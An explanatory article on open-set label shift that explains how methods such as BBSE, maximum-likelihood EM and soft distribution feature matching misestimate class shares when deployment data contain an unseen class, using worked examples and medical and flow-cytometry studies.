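# Open-Set Label Shift: Estimating Class Shares When Deployed Data Contain a Class Absent from Training

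## The problem, the notation and a worked example

Open-set label shift is a machine learning problem that arises when the data a classifier receives in use contain the known classes in different proportions from the training data, along with a class absent from training. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a chest X-ray, to one class on a fixed list. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) introduced the problem under this name and motivated it with medical diagnosis. Disease rates change constantly, and established methods can correct a classifier for such changes, but these methods fail when a disease such as COVID-19 appears and no training label covers it.

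A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot return "none of these", so it puts cases of the new disease under the known labels. Which label it chooses depends on what the disease looks like. Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXseen*, trained chest X-ray models with labels for three diseases and for "no disease", then tested them on images that also showed six other diseases. When one of the six appeared alone, the models tended to report no disease. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-learning algorithms for the interpretation of chest radiographs*, tested a commercial algorithm built to detect major chest diseases such as lung cancer, tuberculosis, ordinary pneumonia and collapsed lung. By contrast, when they ran it on 279 Korean COVID-19 patients, it flagged 95.6% of the 182 who had pneumonia. Combalia and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction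 models for skin cancer diagnosis*, found that the 25 best algorithms in a 2019 contest called 47.1% of the images from untrained categories malignant. A clinic that simply tallied the labels would overcount healthy patients with the *CheXseen* models and cancers with the skin algorithms.

### Source data, target data and the mixture

Source data are the labelled data from training, and target data are the unlabelled data from deployment. The class share of a disease is the fraction of target cases that have it, which epidemiologists call prevalence and many machine learning papers call the class prior. Its source share is the fraction of source cases that have it.

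Label shift means that the class shares change between source and target while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The usual justification is that the class causes the input. Diseases cause symptoms, for example, so an outbreak of pneumonia produces more pneumonia patients without changing what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, contrast this with the better-known assumption of covariate shift, under which the probability of a disease given the symptoms stays fixed. In their example, a cough is much stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than in ordinary times, so an analyst who held that probability fixed would underestimate how likely a coughing patient is to have pneumonia.

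Label shift is still a strong assumption, and a change of scanner could violate it. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) uses the term background shift for any change in the known classes that accompanies a new class. Label shift is the special case in which only the shares of the known classes change.

For the formal version, number the known classes 1 to $k$ and the new class $k+1$. Let $f_j(x)$ be the distribution of inputs $x$ within class $j$, let $s_j$ be the source share of class $j$ and let $\pi_j$ be its share in the target data. The definition that Garg and colleagues give has three parts. Each known class has the same $f_j$ in source and target. The new class has source share zero. Every known class has a source share above some positive constant, so that the training data contain examples of it. The shares of the known classes may otherwise change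 in any way, and the definition places no restriction on what the new class looks like. The target data then follow a mixture:

$$p_t(x) = \pi_1 f_1(x) + \dots + \pi_k f_k(x) + \pi_{k+1} f_{k+1}(x), \qquad \pi_1 + \dots + \pi_{k+1} = 1.$$

An analyst can estimate the left-hand side from the unlabelled target data, and $f_1$ to $f_k$ from the labelled source data. The $k+1$ shares remain unknown, and so does the whole distribution $f_{k+1}$, because the new class has no labelled examples. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* that the equation alone does not determine these unknowns, so any method has to add an assumption about the new class.

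Class $k+1$ includes everything that the source data lack. If two new diseases appear with shares 0.05 and 0.15, they count as one new class with share 0.2, whose distribution is a mixture of the two. In their experiments, Garg and colleagues likewise withheld several classes from the source data and merged them into one.

In the 2019 skin contest, the class shares changed between the training and test sets, and the test set included a new class. *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection* counts 25,331 training images, of which 12,875, or 51%, showed nevi (ordinary moles). *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reports 8,238 test images, with 6,191 in the eight known categories and the remaining quarter in a category called "unknown". Nevi made up 40% of the known test images. Label shift also requires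 that moles look the same in both sets, which these counts can't show.

### Two special cases and two tasks

If the new class has share zero, the last term of the mixture disappears and the problem reduces to ordinary label shift. Lipton and colleagues describe a clinic that trains a pneumonia classifier in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the classifier flags 5% of patients. The clinic wants to know the true rate, which may not be 5% because the classifier produces both false positives and false negatives.

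With only one known class, the problem becomes positive-unlabelled (PU) learning. The analyst has labelled examples of one group, the positives, and an unlabelled mixture of that group and another. Liu and colleagues give an example from ecology, in which field surveys supply confirmed sightings of a species and a second sample covers the wider region, including sites with and without the species. Their example with several known classes is a face-recognition system for access control, where the known classes are the authorised staff and the new class consists of visitors and intruders.

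Open-set label shift involves two tasks: estimating the shares of all $k+1$ classes, including the new one, and assigning each target case to one of them. A health authority ordering test kits needs the shares, while a doctor needs to classify an individual patient. Good performance on one task does not guarantee good performance on the other, since errors on individual cases can cancel in a total. However, once the shares are known, they can be used to classify cases. Subtracting the known classes, weighted by their shares, from the target mixture leaves the distribution of the new class, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class for each case.

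### How the problem differs from out-of-distribution detection

A large, older literature addresses unfamiliar inputs one at a time. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017 and place the field in one framework with four related problems: anomaly detection, novelty detection, outlier detection and open-set recognition. They acknowledge that the differences among the five are often confusing. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), which concerns an electronic nose for detecting diseased roots, formally states a typical method. The system computes a novelty score for each sample. If the score exceeds a threshold, it refers the sample to an "unknown" route. Otherwise it assigns the most probable known class.

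A separate score is needed because the classifier's own confidence is not always reliable. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* notes that classifiers that identify tumours from DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA) may on rare occasions give a high-confidence prediction for a tumour whose type is absent from the training data.

Open-set label shift differs from out-of-distribution detection in its data and its output. A detector can work from source data alone, before any new case arrives. Open-set label shift also supplies an unlabelled target sample that contains the new class, which Garg and colleagues name as the main difference. This sample carries information that no single case does. One odd X-ray may be a rare form of a known disease, but thousands more similar X-rays than the known diseases can produce are evidence of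 something new. A detector returns a decision for each case, and the proportion of cases above its threshold generally differs from the new class's share, which open-set label shift aims to estimate.

### Black-box shift estimation

The two dominant approaches to ordinary label shift, where there is no new class, use the classifier's confusion matrix and maximum likelihood. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker compared them in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), and Zhang still calls them dominant in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). A small example with two known classes, A and B, shows how each works.

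Classes A and B each have a source share of 0.5. The classifier's score for each case falls in one of four cells: confident A, unsure A, unsure B and confident B. In that order, the cells have probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for cases of A, and 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for cases of B. The classifier labels a case A if its score is in one of the first two cells and B otherwise, so it labels 90% of each class correctly.

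The confusion matrix $M$ records, for each true class, the fractions of its cases that the classifier assigns to each label. Column $j$ belongs to true class $j$, and each column sums to 1:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose now that the target data contain A with share 0.375 and B with share 0.625. The classifier will label $0.9 \times 0.375 + 0.1 \times 0.625 = 0.40$ of them A and 0.60 of them B. Counting labels would therefore overestimate the share of A as 0.40, because the classifier mislabels more cases of B as A than cases of A as B.

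Black-box shift estimation, or BBSE, reverses this calculation. Under label shift the error rates within each class stay the same, so the matrix from the source data still holds in the target data. The analyst estimates $M$ on labelled source cases that the classifier did not train on, counts the predicted labels in the target data, and solves

$$M\pi = m,$$

where $m$ is the list of predicted-label shares and $\pi$ the list of class shares. Here the equations are $0.9\pi_A + 0.1\pi_B = 0.40$ and $0.1\pi_A + 0.9\pi_B = 0.60$, and their only solution is 0.375 and 0.625.

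Lipton and colleagues, who named BBSE, found earlier versions of the idea in epidemiology from 1966. They proved that the estimates converge to the true shares as both samples grow, provided that label shift holds, every class in the target data also occurs in the source data, and $M$ is invertible (no column is a weighted combination of the others). The classifier can be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, because $M$ records its errors and the solution corrects for them.

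A poor classifier still makes the estimate more sensitive to sampling error. Solving the two equations gives $\pi_A = (m_A - 0.1)/0.8$, so a sampling error of 0.01 in the predicted share of A causes an error of 0.0125 in the estimate. If the classifier labels only 60% of each class correctly, the divisor falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the same sampling error causes an error of 0.05. At 50%, the columns are identical and the equations no longer have a unique solution.

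### Maximum-likelihood label shift

BBSE uses only the predicted labels, so a confident prediction of A counts the same as an unsure one. Maximum-likelihood label shift (MLLS) uses the classifier's probabilities and finds the class shares that make the classifier's outputs on the target data most likely. Analysts usually compute these shares with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general method for fitting models with hidden quantities, which here are the true classes of the target cases.

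Let $g_j(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $j$ for input $x$. The procedure of Saerens and colleagues begins by setting the target shares equal to the source shares and then repeats two steps. The E-step reweights each case's probabilities by the ratio of the current target share to the source share, and rescales them to sum to 1:

$$r_j(x) = \frac{(\pi_j/s_j)\, g_j(x)}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} (\pi_l/s_l)\, g_l(x)}.$$

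The M-step replaces $\pi_j$ with the average of $r_j(x)$ over all target cases. The two steps alternate until the shares stop changing.

In the example, the correct source probabilities of A in the four cells are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The probability for "unsure A" is 2/3 because A contributes 0.10 of the source data to that cell and B contributes 0.05. Target data with shares of 0.375 for A and 0.625 for B fill the four cells in the proportions 0.2625, 0.1375, 0.1625 and 0.4375. Starting from 0.5, the first pass gives A a share of 0.408. The next two passes give 0.384 and 0.377, and the estimate converges to 0.375, the same value as the BBSE estimate.

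Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might in principle stop at a local peak of the likelihood. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) later proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the likelihood is concave, so any peak is the highest one.

The method requires the classifier's probabilities to be calibrated. For example, among source cases given a 0.8 probability of class A, about 80% should belong to A. Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so Alexandari and colleagues recalibrate the outputs on held-out source data, with a separate correction for each class, before running EM. With that step, MLLS beat BBSE across their image datasets.

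Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, proved that MLLS converges to the true shares if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. They measured squared errors two to ten times lower for MLLS than for BBSE, and attributed the difference to the information BBSE loses when it reduces each classifier output to a label.

Both methods can err in practice even without a new class. In one simulation, Saerens and colleagues trained a small network on equal numbers from two classes, then varied the share of one class in the test data. At a true share of 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. At 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. All four estimates were too close to the 50% share in training, possibly because Saerens and colleagues computed the confusion matrix on the training set, where a network makes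 fewer mistakes than on fresh data, and because the network's probabilities were overconfident for the same reason.

### The example with a new class

Now suppose the target data also contain a class N, absent from training, with share 0.2. Classes A and B keep their ratio of three to five, so their shares fall to 0.3 and 0.5. The classifier places cases of N in the four cells with probabilities 0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so it scores most of them as unsure A.

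| Score cell | Within A | Within B | Within N | Share of source data | Share of target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident A | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Unsure A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Unsure B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Confident B | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Each entry in the last column comes from applying the mixture equation to one cell. For "unsure A", the three classes contribute $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ and $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, which sum to 0.27.

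An analyst can estimate the source shares and the columns for A and B from labelled data, and the last column from the unlabelled target data. The analyst does not observe the column for N or the true shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The figures are for unlimited data, so any gap between an estimate and the true shares comes from the method and its assumptions rather than from a small sample.

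## How standard estimators count a new class as known ones

BBSE and MLLS both assume that every case in the target data belongs to a known class. When a new class appears, both methods still return shares for the known classes that add up to one. They therefore count the new class's cases towards known classes, and which ones depends on how each method calculates the shares.

### The error in black-box shift estimation

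Let $\pi$ now list the true target shares of the $k$ known classes, which sum to $1-\pi_{k+1}$. Let $q$ be the predicted-label distribution of the new class, meaning the fractions of its cases that the classifier assigns to each known label. In the example $q = (0.8, 0.2)$, because the classifier scores 80% of class N as unsure A and 20% as unsure B. The predicted-label shares in the target data are then

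$$m = M\pi + \pi_{k+1}\, q.$$

BBSE solves for the shares as though the second term were absent, by multiplying $m$ by the inverse of the confusion matrix:

$$\hat\pi = M^{-1}m = \pi + \pi_{k+1}\, M^{-1}q.$$

The estimate $M^{-1}q$ equals the true known shares plus an error. Because each column of $M$ sums to one, multiplying a list by $M$ or $M^{-1}$ leaves its total unchanged. Since $q$ sums to one, the estimate does too. Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023), in *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching*, use the same property of the columns to prove that BBSE's shares always sum to one. The true known shares sum to only $1-\pi_{k+1}$, so the error terms sum to exactly $\pi_{k+1}$. The estimator therefore assigns the new class's whole share to the known classes, however accurate the classifier is and however large the samples are.

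In the example, the classifier labels 0.48 of the target cases A and 0.52 B. BBSE returns $(0.48-0.1)/0.8 = 0.475$ for A and 0.525 for B. The true shares are 0.3 and 0.5, so BBSE overestimates A's share by 0.175 and B's by 0.025, which together equal N's share of 0.2.

The list $M^{-1}q$ is the mixture of known classes that would receive predicted labels in the same proportions as the new class. Here it is $(0.875, 0.125)$. A group of 87.5% A and 12.5% B would get the label A in $0.875 \times 0.9 + 0.125 \times 0.1 = 80\%$ of cases, just as N does. BBSE cannot distinguish such a group from N because it uses only the predicted labels.

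Checking the fit does not reveal a new class. With $k$ labels there are $k$ equations for $k$ unknown shares, so an invertible $M$ always gives a perfect fit, whether or not a new class is present. Here, estimated class shares of 0.475 and 0.525 imply predicted-label shares of exactly 0.48 and 0.52, which match the observed values.

The only visible sign of trouble would be a negative share. In the example, the entry of $M^{-1}q$ for class A is $(q_A - 0.1)/0.8$, which is negative only when the classifier labels fewer than 10% of all target cases as A. That threshold is the rate at which it mislabels B as A. If the classifier labelled every case of N as B, BBSE would underestimate A by 0.025 and overestimate B by 0.225, giving shares of 0.275 and 0.725, which both look plausible. With true shares of 0.02 for A, 0.78 for B and 0.2 for N, and with every case of N labelled as B, the predicted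 share of A would be 0.096 and BBSE would return −0.005.

Dussap and colleagues report that BBSE also often returns negative shares simply because some classes are small in the source and target data. They therefore used BBSE+, a version that forbids negative shares. This slightly improved the results, but it also removes the warning that a negative share can give.

### Maximum likelihood and the four score cells

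MLLS applies the same constraint in its E-step, where the probabilities of the known classes sum to one for every target case. Each case of N is therefore counted as one full case of the known classes, split between them according to its score.

On the example's four cells, EM converges to shares of 0.411 for A and 0.589 for B. At these values, it assigns a probability of 0.58 to A for a case in the "unsure A" cell and 0.26 for a case in the "unsure B" cell. Of N's share of 0.2, about 0.104 goes to A and 0.096 to B. This split is more even than BBSE's because MLLS uses the classifier's uncertainty about these cases.

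The result still matches neither the true shares of A and B, which are 0.3 and 0.5, nor their shares among the known cases alone, which are $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ and $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. Both methods would therefore mislead an analyst who knew about N and only wanted the balance between A and B, and BBSE would do so more.

The four cells contain enough information to reveal a problem, unlike the two predicted labels. The next table compares the cell shares that each estimate implies with those in the target data.

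| Score cell | Target data | Implied by BBSE | Implied by MLLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident A | 0.21 | 0.3325 | 0.288 |
| Unsure A | 0.27 | 0.1475 | 0.141 |
| Unsure B | 0.17 | 0.1525 | 0.159 |
| Confident B | 0.35 | 0.3675 | 0.412 |

BBSE's estimate implies a share of confident A cases that is 0.1225 too high and a share of unsure A cases that is 0.1225 too low. These discrepancies cancel when BBSE merges the two cells into the single label A, and the smaller discrepancies for B cancel in the same way. In a sample of 1,000 target cases, the estimate implies about 332 confident A cases, with a sampling error of about 15, while the data would contain about 210.

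No other pair of class shares that sums to one would remove the misfit. The four cell shares sum to one, so only three are independent. The two class shares also sum to one, so only one is independent, which leaves two numbers to check the fit. The check would fail if N filled the four cells in the same proportions as some mixture of A and B, because the fit would be perfect even though the estimate was wrong.

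Biologists face a closely related problem in deconvolution, which estimates the mix of cell types in a piece of tissue. They measure the activity of many genes in the tissue as a whole, then look for the mixture of known cell types that best reproduces the measurements. The gene activity profiles of the known types come from a reference dataset of single cells, which may lack some types because their cells did not survive preparation.

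Mahamune, Jongejan and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of robustness of deconvolution methods for spatial transcriptomics data*, tested eight deconvolution methods on simulated tissue with 13 cell types from human lymph nodes. They removed between one and eleven types from the reference and left the simulated tissue unchanged. Errors grew in proportion to the number of missing types. The relative loss of accuracy was similar across methods, including the one that was most accurate with a complete reference. The researchers also calculated how much of each missing type's share moved to each remaining type, which corresponds to the 0.875 and 0.125 in the example. The methods that were accurate with a complete reference tended to assign the missing share to the types with the most similar gene activity.

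In *Missing cell types in single-cell references impact deconvolution of bulk data*, Ivich, Davidson and colleagues (2025) rebuilt each simulated tissue sample from the estimated shares and the reference profiles, subtracted the result from the original measurements, and searched the remainder for patterns. When the missing cell types were distinctive, each one's true share across the samples closely matched one of the patterns. The match was weaker when the missing types resembled others, and random measurement noise weakened it further. *Discovering reference-missing cell types in bulk transcriptomics* presents DeconX, a method that uses such remainders to estimate how many types are missing and how common they are. Its accuracy also depends on how similar the missing types are to the known ones.

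These studies use gene measurements rather than classifier scores, and they simulate most of their tissue samples, but the problem has the same structure. A missing class is easier to detect in tissue data than with BBSE because there are far more genes than cell types, so a missing type can worsen the fit in many ways.

### Consequences for counts and classifiers

False shares do most harm when someone reads them as a change in prevalence. Suppose a clinic sees 800 patients a month, 300 with disease A and 500 with disease B. An outbreak of a new disease, N, brings in 200 more, and the clinic applies BBSE to all 1,000. It will report 475 cases of A and 525 of B. Recorded cases of A have risen by 58%, although the number of patients with A has not changed. The clinic may order the wrong drugs, and it has no indication that a new disease exists.

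The share of A has fallen from 0.5 in the source data to 0.3, but BBSE estimates it at 0.475 because it counts cases of N as A. Comparing BBSE's estimates of 0.475 and 0.525 with the source shares of 0.5 and 0.5 therefore leads to the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that almost nothing has changed.

The classifier determines which known class appears to grow. One chest X-ray model could count patients with a new disease as healthy, while another could count them as having known chest diseases. *Integration of Bulk and Single-Cell RNA Sequencing Analyses in Biomedicine* notes that in tissue estimates, where shares have to sum to one, an increase in one share affects the others. An error in a single class can therefore look like a general change in the population.

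Estimated shares are also used to adapt classifiers to target data. A common method is to retrain the classifier on the source data, weighting each class by its target share divided by its source share. BBSE's estimates give weights of 0.95 for A and 1.05 for B. The correct balance between the two classes requires weights of 0.75 and 1.25, so BBSE's weights make only a fifth of the needed correction. Reweighting cannot account for N, because the source data contain no cases of it.

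An analyst can instead leave the classifier unchanged and adjust its probabilities with the E-step formula. In the "unsure A" cell, the original classifier gives A a probability of 2/3. Adjusting with BBSE's shares lowers this to 0.64. Adjusting with the correct balance of known classes would lower it to 0.55, the true proportion of A among the known cases in that cell. But most patients in that cell now have N, and only 22% of all patients there have A. A doctor who treats for A whenever the BBSE-adjusted probability exceeds 0.6 would treat everyone in the cell, including the 78% who do not have A.

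### Distribution feature matching

Dussap and colleagues asked which estimators could resist a new class, and they began by putting several methods into a common form. Their framework, distribution feature matching, starts by turning each input into a list of numbers, called its features. The analyst averages the features over each known class in the source data and over all the target data. The estimated shares are those whose mixture of class averages lies closest to the target average:

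$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \Big\| \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j \bar\Phi_j - \bar\Phi_t \Big\|^2, \qquad \pi_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j = 1.$$

Here $\bar\Phi_j$ is the average feature vector for class $j$, and $\bar\Phi_t$ is the average for the target data. If the features encode only the classifier's predicted label, each $\bar\Phi_j$ is a column of the confusion matrix, and the procedure is BBSE with shares constrained to be nonnegative. If they encode which of the four cells a score falls in, the averages are the columns of cell probabilities in the worked example.

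Dussap and colleagues first bounded the error under ordinary label shift. The bound shrinks as the samples grow and as the class averages get further apart. With two classes, the error is inversely proportional to the distance between their averages. For BBSE in the example, this gives the same divisor of 0.8 that determined how strongly a sampling error affects the estimate.

When a new class violates the label shift assumption, its effect on the estimate depends on where its average lies relative to those of the known classes. Each class average is a point in space, and with two known classes, the average of any mixture of them lies on the line between their points. A new class moves the target average away from where the known classes alone would put it. Part of this displacement may run along the line and part at right angles to it. Matching finds the nearest point on the line, so the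 part at right angles has no effect on the result once the samples are large. The part along the line biases the estimate, and more data do not reduce that bias.

In BBSE, a new class cannot move the average prediction at right angles to the space that the known classes span. With two labels, every average is a pair of numbers that sums to one, so all averages lie on a single line. Class A is at $(0.9, 0.1)$, B is at $(0.1, 0.9)$, and the new class N is between them at $(0.8, 0.2)$. With $k$ known classes, the $k$ predicted-label shares also sum to one, so they always lie in the flat space that those classes span. Any effect of a new class on the predicted labels therefore looks like a change in the known shares. For this reason, Dussap and colleagues expected no particular robustness from BBSE.

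Using four cells allows more flexibility, but requiring the shares to sum to one still makes the procedure count every case as one of the known classes. Matching the four cells under this requirement gives shares of 0.412 and 0.588, almost the same as MLLS.

Dussap and colleagues therefore introduced a "soft" version, which lets the shares sum to less than one. This is equivalent to adding an imaginary class whose features are all zero and giving it the share not assigned to the known classes. On the four cells, soft matching estimates shares of 0.364 for A and 0.540 for B, leaving 0.097 unassigned.

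| | A | B | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.200 (class N) |
| BBSE | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0 |
| MLLS | 0.411 | 0.589 | 0 |
| Four-cell matching, sum fixed at one | 0.412 | 0.588 | 0 |
| Four-cell matching, soft | 0.364 | 0.540 | 0.097 |

Soft matching comes closest to the true shares of A and B taken together, roughly halving the total error. It does not find the new class's share, because N overlaps with A and B in the two unsure cells, so some of its cases can be counted as A or B. If all of N's cases had fallen in a fifth cell with no cases from A or B, soft matching would have left the full 0.2 unassigned. Recovering the share despite an overlap requires a different kind of estimator and an assumption about where the new class is absent.

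Softening the requirement doesn't change BBSE's answer in this example, because shares of 0.475 and 0.525 already reproduce the predicted labels exactly and no other shares do.

In the general bound for soft matching, the error that remains as the samples grow depends on how much of the new class's average lies in the space spanned by the known classes' averages. This error disappears when the new class's average is at right angles to all the known ones. Whether this happens depends on the features, and Dussap and colleagues identified a favourable case in features based on a Gaussian kernel. This kernel measures the similarity of two inputs and falls rapidly towards zero as they move apart. With such features, the average of a new class far from the known ones is almost at right angles to their averages.

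Comparing every pair of inputs is slow on large datasets. Dussap and colleagues replaced the exact kernel with an approximation called random Fourier features, which cut the computation on large samples from almost two minutes to less than a second. The analyst still has to choose how quickly the similarity falls with distance. The paper's rule is to use the value that best separates the known classes in the source data. This requires no target labels, but it can't ensure that an unseen class will also be well separated.

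### Experiments with withheld classes

Dussap and colleagues tested this analysis on simulated data with five known classes, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in two to ten dimensions. They added a sixth distribution to the target data and raised its share from 0 to 30%. They call this contamination, meaning cases that belong to no known class. These cases were either spread evenly over the whole range of the data, drawn from a Gaussian class far from the known ones, or drawn from a Gaussian class in the middle of them.

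One experiment compared four methods: the Gaussian kernel method, its soft version, a soft version of BBSE+, and a soft method based on the energy kernel. All four were accurate without contamination and still did fairly well when contamination was evenly spread, where the soft Gaussian method did best. That method also had a clear advantage when the new class was far from the known ones, as the theory predicted. The theory offers no such protection when the new class is close to the known ones and so easier to confuse with them.

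The Gaussian kernel did worse without the soft version than with it, so good features alone were not enough. The energy kernel wasn't robust even with the soft version. Dussap and colleagues suggest this is because the energy kernel's values can remain large for inputs that are far apart, so a distant class need not be at right angles to the known ones.

They then used real measurements of immune cells from flow cytometry, in which a machine passes cells one at a time through a laser beam and records how strongly each one glows at several wavelengths. These readings help specialists identify each cell's type. The dataset, from the Human Immunology Project Consortium, contained 63 samples from seven laboratories, which had each analysed three replicates from each of three patients. Specialists had sorted the cells into ten categories by hand, using seven markers.

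Dussap and colleagues merged the replicates for each patient and used one patient as source data and patients from the same laboratory as target data. Measurements varied considerably between laboratories, so mixing laboratories would have violated the label shift assumption. They first ran the methods with every category present, then removed one category at a time from the source data only. The withheld categories they report averaged between 1.2% and 24.1% of the cells. The soft Gaussian kernel was again the most robust method, and its advantage was greatest when the withheld category was large.

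This is better evidence than the simulations, since the withheld cells were real and many were closely related to the cells that remained. The source and target data also came from different patients. But all the data came from a single laboratory, and a deployed system might well have to handle differences between laboratories.

Dussap's (2024) doctoral thesis, *A unified framework for label shift quantification*, repeats the tests with new data and reports the errors in figures. It compares four methods: plain counting of predicted labels, BBSE+, and soft matching with the energy and Gaussian kernels. It also provides a lower bound on error. If a method's estimated shares of the known classes sum to one, its errors on those classes must add up to at least the new class's share. With a new share of 20% and five known classes, the average error per known class is at least 4 percentage points,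 unless the method leaves some cases unassigned.

The following table gives the average error per known class, in percentage points, when the new class makes up 20% of the target data. The simulated data have five dimensions.

| New class | Plain count | BBSE+ | Energy kernel | Gaussian kernel | Minimum if shares sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, close to known classes | 4.30 | 4.59 | 7.40 | 4.34 | 4.00 |
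| Simulated, far from known classes | 4.59 | 5.93 | 12.43 | 0.69 | 4.00 |
| T cells in blood data | 6.86 | 7.08 | not tested | 2.97 | 6.67 |

The Gaussian kernel easily beat the minimum when the new class was far from the known ones. It kept this advantage in larger outbreaks. When the new class made up 70% of the deployed data, the kernel's error was 2.13 points, compared with 18.41 for BBSE+. The kernel did slightly worse than a plain count when the new class was as close to the known classes as they were to each other.

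BBSE+ did worse than the plain count in all three rows, even though it is meant to correct that count. As the derivation above shows, inverting the confusion matrix can subtract from one known class and add more than the new class's entire share to another, which makes the total error larger than that share. The correction is valid only for errors the classifier makes on known classes.

The last row comes from 29 patients whose samples contained T cells, B cells, natural killer cells and plasma cells. Dussap withheld the T cells, the most common type. The Gaussian kernel's error was 2.97 points, less than half of BBSE+'s 7.08 but well above the kernel's own 0.25 with no new class. Each patient's cells supplied both the source data and the resampled target data, so the known cells looked the same in both, which made the test easier.

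### Guarantees for a small new class

Soft matching is robust to a new class of any size if the class lies in a favourable direction. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) proves a result for MLLS that holds for any kind of new class but is useful only when the class is small.

Lecestre's target is the balance among the known classes. Let $\rho_j = \pi_j/(1-\pi_{k+1})$ be the share of class $j$ among known cases, which in the example is 0.375 for A and 0.625 for B. Let $n$ be the number of target cases. If the classifier's source probabilities are correct, then with probability at least $1-e^{-\xi}$,

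$$C\,\|\hat\pi - \rho\|_1^2 \;\le\; \pi_{k+1} + \frac{k\log(n/k) + \xi}{n}.$$

The left-hand side contains the square of the total absolute error over the known classes. The constant $C$ depends on how distinct the known classes are. The first term on the right is the share of the new class, and the second is a sampling error that shrinks as $n$ grows. Setting $\xi = 3$ gives a bound that holds with 95% probability.

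The proof has three steps. First, Lecestre shows that maximum likelihood belongs to a family of robust estimators. The mixture such an estimator selects is as close to the true target distribution as the best available mixture, up to a constant factor and sampling error. The distance here is the Hellinger distance, which is at most one, so even a new class very unlike the known ones has a limited effect. Second, the mixture of known classes with shares $\rho$ has a squared distance of at most $\pi_{k+1}$ from the target distribution, whatever the new class looks like. Third, if the known classes are distinct, two mixtures can be close only when their shares are close.

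The bound implies that the error caused by the new class vanishes as $\pi_{k+1}$ approaches zero, even if the new class looks exactly like a known class. In the example, the error is smaller than the bound allows. If N's share falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and A and B keep their ratio, the MLLS estimate for A falls from 0.411 to 0.378, and its distance from the correct 0.375 shrinks from 0.036 to 0.003. The choice of target also matters less when the new class is small, because the known shares and the rescaled known shares are almost equal.

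Lecestre takes the bound to support Saerens and colleagues' observation that EM seemed more robust than the confusion-matrix method. The bound alone does not establish this, because BBSE's error is similarly limited. Relative to the rescaled shares, that error is $\pi_{k+1}(M^{-1}q - \rho)$, which shrinks in proportion to the new class's share. In the example, BBSE's error for A falls from 0.100 to 0.010 when the new share falls tenfold.

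MLLS is closer than BBSE in both cases, but this depends on the classifier being unsure about N. If the classifier scored every case of N as confident A, with N's share at 0.2, MLLS would estimate A at 0.534 and BBSE at 0.525. MLLS gives more weight to confident scores, which is a disadvantage when the classifier is confidently wrong.

The bound gives very little information when the new class is large. The proof multiplies the distance between the target distribution and the best mixture by 150, and the main sampling term by 2.1 million. In the four-cell example, even with unlimited data, the bound limits the squared error only to about 3,800 times the new share. The total absolute error between two lists of shares cannot exceed 2, so its square cannot exceed 4, and the bound is informative only when the new share is below about 0.1%. With N at 0.2, the bound is 755, while the actual squared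 error for MLLS is 0.005. Constants in proofs of this kind are often far larger than necessary, so the result is best read as describing how the error behaves when the new class is very small.

More target data do not make a larger new-class share tolerable, because they reduce only the second term. Lecestre notes that performance stays close to the ideal case while the new class's share is small compared with $k\log(n/k)/n$. With two known classes, this quantity is 0.0017 (17 cases) for 10,000 target cases and 0.000026 (26 cases) for a million.

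## When unlabelled data can reveal the new class's share

In the example, soft matching left 9.7% of the target cases unassigned, about half of the new class's true share. The target data alone can't determine the true share, because many different shares are consistent with the same data.

Liu and colleagues prove this with a short construction. Choose any number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, keep that fraction of every known class's share, and count the remaining cases as part of the new class. The altered shares are

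$$\pi_j^* = \rho\,\pi_j \;\;(j \le k), \qquad \pi_{k+1}^* = 1-\rho(1-\pi_{k+1}),$$

and the altered new class has the distribution

$$f_{k+1}^*(x) = \frac{(1-\rho)\sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j f_j(x) + \pi_{k+1}f_{k+1}(x)}{\pi_{k+1}^*}.$$

Multiplying the altered shares by their distributions and adding them up gives the original target distribution, whatever the value of $\rho$.

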